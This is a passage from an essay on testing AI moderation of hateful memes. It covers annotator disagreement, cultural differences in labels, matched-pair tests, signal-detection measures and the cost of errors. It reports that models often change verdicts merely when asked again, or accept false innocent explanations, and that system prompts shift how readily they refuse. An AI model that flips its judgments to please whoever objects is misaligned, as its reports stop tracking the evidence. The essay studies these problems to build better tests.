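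Under the written procedure, the team kept a post if two of the three annotators agreed, but the kappa scores suggest that it removed nearly every post with a dissenting annotator. With H-VLI's mix of labels, a kappa of 0.59 before filtering implies a split vote on roughly three in ten posts, which is close to the share removed for lack of consensus. The kappa of 0.94 after filtering means that only about one in 20 of the remaining posts can have had a split vote. Many of the real tweets had already passed a similar filter, since the team took them from MMHS150K only if all three crowdworkers had agreed.

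The 276 mismatched posts are a different kind of loss. When an AI model wrote the caption, the intended label was the one the team had asked it to produce, and the team dropped the post if most annotators read it differently. A real poster whose joke misfires is in much the same position, and would be especially likely to offer an explanation.

H-VLI still contains memes in which the picture reverses the meaning of the words, but the annotators all interpreted most of these memes the same way, and an explanation adds least when everyone already agrees on the meaning.

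Botelho and colleagues' figures show which posts a filter of this kind can remove. Before an expert settled the disputes, their annotators had agreed on 69% of the tweets that ended up with no special label, but on only 29% of the hateful ones, 15% of the counterspeech and 14% of the reclaimed slurs. Keeping only the agreed tweets would have left about 17 of 113 examples of counterspeech and 51 of 366 reclaimed slurs. (These rates seem to require agreement on further questions too, such as whether the hate was in the text or the picture, so a filter on the main label alone would probably keep more.)

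Leaving disputed posts out of a test set also makes models look better than they are. Botelho and colleagues' best model had an F1 of 0.771 on all the test tweets, 0.845 on those where the annotators had agreed about the main label and 0.692 on the rest. The model dates from 2021, but newer ones will probably also do worse on disputed posts.

Filtering out disputed posts removes some careless labels along with the hard cases. When Botelho and colleagues reviewed that model's errors, they judged that the model was right and the annotators were wrong in 25% of them. The final kappa doesn't show how many of the removed posts were carelessly labeled and how many were hard cases.

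### Keeping the disagreement

Defenders of filtering can reply that a benchmark needs correct answers to score models against. If half the annotators call a meme hateful and half call it harmless, neither answer from a model is more correct than the other, and scores on a benchmark full of such memes would mostly reflect luck.

When annotators disagree about a meme, researchers can keep the spread of answers instead of forcing a single label. If four of six annotators call a meme sexist, its "soft label" is 0.67, and a model that gives a probability of 0.6 is closer than one that gives 0.99. *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026* (2026) describes a system for finding sexist memes that learns from labels like these. A model that has learned which memes people disagree about could also send them to a human.

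Soft labels need a lot of annotators. With three votes, the label can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. Gomez and colleagues found no significant difference when they used the votes instead of a single verdict. Röttger and colleagues think a representative spread takes dozens or even hundreds of people per item.

An average also doesn't show who disagreed. If three of ten annotators call the train meme hateful, its label is 0.3, which looks like mild doubt even if those three are the only annotators of Indian descent. It is therefore better to publish each annotator's answer and relevant background, as far as privacy allows. A platform would still have to decide how much objection justifies removing the meme.

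### One set of memes in five countries

Annotators in different countries also label the same memes differently. For *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) translated 300 English memes into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. At least five people in each of the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China labeled every meme. The majority label was the same in all five countries for only 44% of the memes. American annotators called 51% hateful and Chinese annotators 63%.

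Only the German annotators judged a meme with the caption "just in time for new year in cologne" to be hateful. Cologne recorded about 1,200 criminal complaints from New Year's Eve 2015, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and the events set off a bitter argument about refugees. Someone who had never heard of this might read the caption as a remark about travel, so people in Mexico City would find the explanation "I just meant the party" much more convincing than people in Cologne would.

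On average, two countries gave the same label to 74% of memes, with a low of 67% for the United States and India. When Bui and colleagues formed random groups from all five countries, the groups agreed on 79%, so much of the disagreement would apparently remain even if culture made no difference.

Annotators can't easily judge how readers from another culture would interpret a meme. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *MemeBridge* that people who tried to do this were often inaccurate. Language models had some cross-cultural understanding but often struggled with sophisticated interpretations.

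Bui and colleagues also compared five models with each country's labels. On the English memes, GPT-4o (2024) matched the American labels 75.8% of the time and the Indian labels 63.1%. In 42 of 50 combinations of model, language and input, the model's answers were closest to the American labels. Asking in the local language made no meaningful difference, and naming the country in the prompt generally lowered accuracy. Americans flagged the fewest memes, but leniency probably doesn't fully explain why GPT-4o matched them best. A model that was merely lenient should match the Chinese labels worst, and GPT-4o matched the Indian labels less often than the Chinese ones.

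### Translated captions and local prompts

Bui and colleagues took their memes from a mainly English website. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) wanted memes from the cultures themselves. For *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, they combined existing collections in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish, and tested seven general models and two trained specifically for hateful memes. The German collection seems to be Bui and colleagues' translated one.

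Translating the captions lowered the general models' scores. In one Arabic meme, someone in a lovers' quarrel complains, "You made me hate girls." Arabic speakers take this as harmless exaggeration, but the English version looks like hatred of a protected group. Native speakers had rated the Arabic-to-English translations 3.75 out of 4 for preserving meaning, so even a good translation can lose the tone. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the words inside the pictures stayed in the original language and no longer matched the caption.

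Wang and colleagues conclude that prompts in the local language significantly improve detection. Their own results don't support this as a general rule. These are average macro-F1 scores over the six languages for four of the models, where "example" means one sample meme for each label:

| Model | English prompt | Local prompt | English prompt, example | Local prompt, example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
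| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 66.3 | 67.1 | 66.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 62.1 | 55.3 | 65.7 | 65.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 55.7 | 54.9 | 65.2 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 52.2 | 49.2 | 52.0 | 55.7 |

Without examples in the prompt, five of the seven general models did worse with local-language prompts. Adding examples helped more often, but it could reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. On the Arabic memes, switching GPT-4o mini from an English to an Arabic prompt raised the share of harmless memes it flagged from 22% to 57%. Adding examples to the Arabic prompt cut that share to 10%, but raised the share of hateful memes it missed from 7% to 36%. The German results are especially unreliable because the error rates for these four models are nearly all multiples of one-eighth or one-eleventh, which suggests they were tested on only about 19 memes.

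Wang and colleagues also report a "systematic convergence toward Western safety norms", but they compared each answer only with the labels that came with the meme, not with the judgments of Western annotators. A wrong answer about an Arabic meme therefore shows only that the answer differed from the Arabic labels, which could happen for many reasons. Bui and colleagues' comparison is better evidence that models' judgments lean towards American ones, though it covers only models from 2024.

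The person who posted the Arabic complaint could truthfully explain that nobody takes the phrase literally. A moderator who speaks Arabic could confirm this at once, but a model given only the English caption would have little to check it against.

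## How to measure both kinds of error

Two moderation models can be about equally accurate and make opposite mistakes. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, gave several models about 1,400 text items from seven safety benchmarks and had them flag each item or leave it alone. About half of the items were harmful. Four of the models show the range:

| Model | Accuracy | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
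|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (2025) | 84.7% | 24.9% | 5.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B (2024) | 82.7% | 7.5% | 27.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B (2024) | 67.8% | 54.1% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 53.6% | 7.7% | 84.8% |

GPT-4.1-mini and Gemma 2 are only two points apart in accuracy, but Gemma 2 flagged nearly five times as many harmless items and GPT-4.1-mini missed more than three times as many harmful ones.

Accuracy is even less useful when hateful posts are rare. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* estimates that an average of 0.29% of tweets across eight languages were hateful on one day in September 2022. A program that never flagged anything would have been right 99.7% of the time.

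A test should report the hit rate (H), the share of hateful memes that the model flags, separately from the false-alarm rate (FA), the share of harmless memes that it flags. Over-acceptance lowers H, and over-flagging raises FA.

### Matched pairs

Even separate rates for the two kinds of error don't show what a model is reacting to. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests this with harmless sentences that differ as little as possible from hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" and "I hate immigrants". The benign confounders in Facebook's 2020 meme challenge follow the same principle.

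The team chose what to test after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at 16 organisations, most of which monitor and report online hate. They then built 29 small tests with 3,728 short texts, 69% of them hateful. Jigsaw's Perspective, tested in December 2020, correctly classified 89.5% of the hateful texts but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. It correctly classified just 16% of the counterspeech that quoted hate and 4% of the sentences that negate a hateful statement, such as "No Muslim deserves to die".

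SiftNinja, another commercial filter, got 86.6% of the harmless texts right. But it flagged 13% of the harmless texts and only 9% of the hateful ones, so a text it flagged was less likely to be hateful than one it didn't.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten languages, and FBHM, by Bhaskar and colleagues, adapted it to memes. The original HateCheck leaves out humour, because the interviewees and the literature didn't agree on which jokes are hateful. It also presents each sentence without context. These choices suit a test that needs clear answers, but they exclude most of the cases in which a poster would offer an innocent explanation.

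### A test for explanations

The same method can isolate the effect of an explanation if only the explanation changes and not the meme. No published test seems to do this fully for memes, so this design combines parts of several studies. The closest is the reviewer-comment experiment by Lu and colleagues, but it used only text and had no disputed posts, and the neutral request came only after a false comment.

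Trained annotators should label the memes using a written policy and the facts behind each one. The test needs memes they agree are hateful, memes they agree are harmless, and memes they still disagree about. The harmless memes should look about as suspicious as the hateful ones, because we learn little about a model when it accepts an innocent explanation for an obviously harmless image.

The model first judges each meme without being given an explanation. The tester then continues the conversation in three separate copies, giving the model a true explanation in one, a false explanation in another, and a neutral request to look again in the third.

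| Meme | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Settled as hateful | A report that correctly says what the meme means | The poster's innocent explanation |
| Settled as harmless | The poster's innocent explanation | An accusation that the meme is hateful |
| Disputed | An account whose facts check out | The same account with an invented fact |

The innocent explanations should have the same wording for hateful and harmless memes. For example, "The 88 is my car's number" is true if the picture shows a racing car with that number and false if the 88 has nothing to do with a car. A model that ignores the picture then has to treat both memes alike. If the wording differs, it could reveal the answer, as it may have done in H-VLI.

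The comparisons show different things:

- No explanation against the neutral request shows how often the model changes its mind merely because someone asks again.
- The neutral request against the false explanation shows how far a bad argument misleads it. For hateful memes this measures over-acceptance, and for harmless ones over-flagging.
- The neutral request against the true explanation shows how well it uses good evidence.
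- The true explanation against the false one, on disputed memes, shows whether it checks facts when the label itself is uncertain. The tester can show the same explanations to people and compare how far their votes move.

For the settled memes, these rates summarise the changes:

over-acceptance flip rate = hateful memes passed after a false explanation ÷ hateful memes flagged at first

over-flagging flip rate = harmless memes flagged after a false explanation ÷ harmless memes passed at first

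correction rate = wrong first verdicts put right after a true explanation ÷ all wrong first verdicts

The tester should use the neutral request to measure how many answers change anyway, then subtract those changes, as Huang and Zhang did. This control matters because such changes can be common. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a bare "are you sure?" flipped 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks.

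Small differences in wording can spoil such a test. SycEval, a benchmark, had reported that models give in more often when an objection comes before their answer than after it. Gupta and colleagues audited the benchmark and found that some of the early objections named the answer the user wanted, while the corresponding late ones didn't. Naming the answer raised the share of replies that followed the user by 14 to 50 percentage points. Once both kinds of objection named it, the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons.

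An explanation that ends "so it isn't hateful" includes a label, unlike a neutral request. The test therefore needs another control that claims the meme is harmless (or hateful) without giving a reason. If that claim changes the model's answers as much as the full explanation does, the model is responding to the label and not the argument.

Gupta and colleagues also collected 20 replies to each prompt, because a model that gives in a fifth of the time may never do so in its single most likely reply. It would also be worth attributing the same explanation to different people, such as the poster, a friend or a reviewer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) has a user and an outside source each back a different wrong answer, to test whether models defer to the user in particular or to any claim in the prompt.

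The direction of the errors can also depend on which letter stands for which answer. When Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag", the direction reversed in 4 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, all with Gemma 2 or OLMo 2. A tester can ask half of the questions with the letters swapped and average the results.

### Better judgment or just more leniency

If a model wrongly flags fewer harmless memes when given explanations, the explanations may have helped it recognize harmless memes, or it may have become less likely to flag any meme. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people make uncertain judgments, distinguishes between these two effects.

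The theory treats the model as giving each meme a score for how hateful it seems and flagging every meme above some threshold. Hateful memes have higher scores on average, but the two groups overlap. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the groups' averages, in standard deviations, so it measures how well the model separates them. The threshold c is measured from the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means that the model is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means that it flags readily. The formulas are

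d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)],

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. By these formulas, GPT-4.1-mini has a d′ of about 2.3 in Hu's test and Gemma 2 about 2.0, which is fairly similar. Their thresholds are far apart, at about 0.45 and −0.42.

In a hypothetical example, a platform has 10,000 ambiguous memes, 500 of which are hateful. Every poster offers an innocent explanation, which is true for the harmless memes and false for the hateful ones.

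| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful memes caught | 400 (80%) | 300 (60%) |
| Hateful memes left up | 100 | 200 |
| Harmless memes wrongly flagged | 950 (10%) | 380 (4%) |
| Accuracy | 89.5% | 94.2% |
| d′ | 2.12 | 2.00 |
| c | 0.22 | 0.75 |

With the explanations, the model wrongly flags 570 fewer harmless memes but misses 100 more hateful ones. Accuracy rises by almost five points, though flagging nothing would raise it further, to 95%. The model's ability to tell hateful memes from harmless ones (d′) barely changes, while its bias against flagging (c) more than triples.

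The flip and correction rates would have made the model look much better. If every changed verdict went from "hateful" to "harmless", the model corrected 60% of its false alarms (570 of 950) and gave up only 25% of its correct flags (100 of 400). These rates don't show that it could tell true explanations from false ones, because most of the harmless memes it had wrongly flagged were close to the threshold, and any rise in the threshold would have released them. If the platform had ignored the explanations and only raised the threshold, with d′ still at 2.12, the model would have caught 323 hateful memes instead of 300, at the same 380 false alarms.

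A model that really used the explanations might catch the same 80% of hateful memes and wrongly flag only 4% of the harmless ones, which would give it a d′ of 2.59.

Real models often respond to changed instructions much as the lenient model does. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under different standing instructions. All 13 refused more readily when the instructions stressed refusing (average c of 0.30) than when they stressed answering (average c of 0.55). The instructions had smaller and less consistent effects on d′. The newest models in the test, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 (both 2026), judged only about 30 requests under each instruction, so their individual results are rough.

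Stating how common something is can also move the threshold. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were AI-written. Changing the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% moved c by 1.19 on average and d′ by only 0.14. A moderation prompt that mentions how many posts are hateful could have a similar effect, so the prompts for different conditions have to differ only in the explanation.

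In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) found that supplying a dataset's own definition of hate speech changed up to 28% of models' judgments but did not consistently improve them. Counting changed answers is therefore of little use without checking which way they changed.

These measures have limits of their own:

- **Small samples.** With 500 hateful memes, the fall in d′ from 2.12 to 2.00 could be chance. With only 50, each value of d′ would be uncertain by about 0.4 in either direction.
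- **Perfect scores.** If a model flags none of the harmless memes, z(FA) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of memes, so 0 out of 50 becomes 0.5 out of 51, or about 1%.
- **Different test sets.** A value of c depends on the examples in the test. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, warn against comparing it across benchmarks, so a c of 0.75 on one collection of memes may mean something quite different on another.
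- **Unequal spread.** The formulas assume that scores for hateful and harmless memes vary equally.

The last assumption may well be false. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, studied how well three small models' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones, and found unequal spread in all 42 conditions. If hateful memes varied more than harmless ones to the degree Cacioli reports, raising the threshold as in the example would by itself raise the calculated d′ to between 2.2 and 2.35. A fall to 2.00 would then point to a real loss in the model's ability to tell hateful memes from harmless ones. Cacioli's models answered trivia questions, so the size of the effect for memes is unknown. AUC avoids the assumption but requires the model's score for each meme.

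Measuring sensitivity (d′) separately from the threshold (c) helps a platform decide what to fix. Dong and colleagues changed models' readiness to act by adjusting their internal activations, and later by retraining them to imitate the adjusted versions. This retraining moved the threshold without significantly changing sensitivity. Training the models on the correct answers moved the threshold and also raised sensitivity. An overly lenient model may therefore need only a different threshold, but a model that can't distinguish true explanations from false ones needs better training or more evidence.

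### What a missed meme costs

In the example, the platform exchanges 100 more missed hateful memes for 570 fewer wrongful removals. This pays only if a missed hateful meme costs less than 5.7 wrongful removals. Hu gives a general formula for the average cost per item,

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × (1 − H),

where π is the share of items that are hateful and λ is the cost of a missed hateful item, counted in wrongful removals. The break-even λ depends heavily on π, even if the model behaves exactly the same way. So does precision, the share of flagged memes that really are hateful:

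| Share of memes that are hateful | Precision without explanations | Precision with explanations | Break-even λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29% | 2% | 4% | 103 |
| 5% | 30% | 44% | 5.7 |
| 20% | 67% | 79% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 89% | 94% | 0.3 |

Half of the test memes in Facebook's 2020 challenge are hateful, so a model could have excellent precision there and still be wrong about almost everything it flags on an ordinary feed, where hateful memes are much rarer. Hit and false-alarm rates carry over somewhat better, but only if the memes are similarly difficult. A platform should estimate π, the share of memes that are hateful, separately for each place where it uses the model, because the share in an appeals queue may be very different from the share in the feed.

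No formula can determine λ. A satirist who has lost an account and a family whose murdered relatives are the subject of a joke would choose very different values. In practice a company usually chooses, sometimes without saying so. In *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), Bachar, Levi and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Zefr, estimated the cost of a mistake from projected business losses when customers leave because of undetected errors. They used the same cost for both kinds of mistake. Memes that attack a small minority might drive away few customers, so this method could value the harm to that minority at almost nothing.

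Governments influence λ through fines. Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of a company's global turnover, and Germany's Network Enforcement Act, in force in 2022, allowed up to €50 million. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* treats such fines as the price of failing to remove illegal content such as hate speech. It estimates that preventing 80% of users' exposure to hateful tweets in English would have cost Twitter about 1.3% of its revenue. Fines for missed hate give a company a reason to raise λ, which also means removing more satire unless wrongful removals are penalized too.

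A platform that never states its λ still acts on one. If the assumptions behind d′ hold and the platform chose its threshold to minimise cost, then

λ = (1 − π) / (π × e^(c × d′)).

In the example, the model without explanations acts as if a missed hateful meme were about 12 times as bad as a wrongful removal. When the model is given the posters' explanations, this ratio falls to about 4. The explanations changed the policy, even though nobody at the platform decided to give less weight to missed hateful memes.

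Platforms would do better to state a ratio, explain it and publish both error rates, so that outsiders could object. A single ratio probably won't suit every case. A meme with a million views can hurt more people than one with 50. An appeal can restore a wrongly removed joke, but nobody can make viewers unsee a hateful meme. Outsiders would also need to check the ratio against practice. Five months after that day in 2022, only 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone, and violent ones were no more likely to be gone than others.

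### When to send a case to a person

A model can leave some cases to a human reviewer. If p is the probability that a meme is hateful, leaving it up has an expected loss of λp, and removing it has an expected loss of 1 − p. If reviewers always judged correctly, a platform should request a review whenever it costs less than the smaller of these two losses.

Suppose a missed hateful meme counts as five wrongful removals (λ = 5) and a human review counts as 0.3. With these invented values, the platform should leave a meme up if p, the probability that it is hateful, is below 6%, remove it if p is above 70%, and otherwise send it to a person. Most of the review range is below 50% because a missed hateful meme counts for more than a wrongful removal. A rule that sent only memes near 50% to people would leave up many that they should review.

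This works only if the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the memes it rates at 70% are hateful. All six general-purpose models in Hu's main comparison were overconfident. A standard remedy, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of each answer by a constant T. The best T ranged from 2.7 for OLMo 2 to 9.0 for Llama 3.1. At T = 9.0, a rating of 99% becomes about 62%. The correction reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

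Temperature scaling doesn't change the verdicts or the order of the scores, so it can't make a model's mistakes easier to find. Hu tested how well the scores identify mistakes by sending the least confident half of the items to a reviewer. Gemma 2's error rate was 17.3% on all items and 8.4% on the remaining half. Of the six models, only Qwen2.5-32B (2024) had a lower calibration error than OLMo 2, but OLMo 2's error rate on the remaining half was still 24.7%.

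Calibration is also hard to define for disputed memes. If six in ten people call a meme hateful, a model that gives it a 60% chance of being hateful matches their disagreement. But the usual measure compares the model's probability with the majority label, so on a set of such memes it would treat 60% as 40 points too low. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of cyberbullying, cites an argument that the measure is unsound for this reason. It adds that earlier work had left open whether moderators should be sent the comments annotators disagree about rather than those the model is uncertain about.

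Bachar and colleagues trained a small second model to predict when the main one is wrong. The main model could answer "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". Separating the last two is useful for judging innocent explanations. If the evidence is inconclusive, a reviewer can look for the racing car or the politician's speech. If the definition is inconclusive, more facts about the meme won't help, and someone has to clarify the policy. On collections that included images and several languages, the method balanced accuracy and cost better than existing measures of uncertainty. Asking the main model to reason step by step made it more confident and less well calibrated.

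Their cost formula, though, counts the benefit of catching a mistake twice, because it adds a cost for every mistake the system lets through and also subtracts one for every mistake it catches. They set the cost of a review at 0.64 times the cost of a mistake, so a case should go to a person only if the model is more than 64% likely to be wrong. The double counting lowers that threshold to 32%.

Checking for low confidence won't catch every mistake that a false explanation causes, because a model can give its new verdict with high confidence. A platform could also judge each meme with and without the explanation, and send it to a person if the two verdicts differ. In the example, that would be 670 memes out of 10,000. If the reviewers got them all right, the platform would catch 400 hateful memes, the same number as without explanations, and wrongly flag only 380 harmless ones, the same number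 as with them. Real reviewers would do worse, as the 40 who approved the Knin cartoon did, and the rule misses any meme that the model gets wrong both times. Still, this method requires little of the explanation, which only has to help identify the memes a person should review.

Ranking posts also helps when there are too few reviewers. In the study of Twitter, no threshold gave both high precision and a high hit rate, but about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores. Reviewers checking that group would still find only about one hateful tweet in 22. In a simulation based on the staffing level Twitter reported, reviewers who started with the tweets that seemed most hateful and most popular prevented about a quarter of the exposure to hate.

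### Keeping the test current

A test of coded memes goes out of date faster than most tests. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that HateCheck is static and can't measure how models cope with changes in language. The correct label for a meme can also change, as it did for the OK hand sign. A model can also do well on an old test because its training data included the memes or articles explaining them.

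Each label should have a date and a record of the policy the annotators applied. A tester can keep one fixed set of memes and, every few months, add a new set of memes that appeared after the model's training ended. If d′ stays the same on the fixed set but is lower on the new one, the model may be missing newer codes. The new memes may also just be harder, so the tester should check whether people find them harder too.

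Testers also need to replace the explanations, because hateful posters will adopt whichever excuses work, and a test built from last year's excuses will make the model look safer than it is. Publishing the newest explanations would help posters adopt them faster. Testers can instead publish the results and the older material, and give the current set only to auditors who agree to keep it private.
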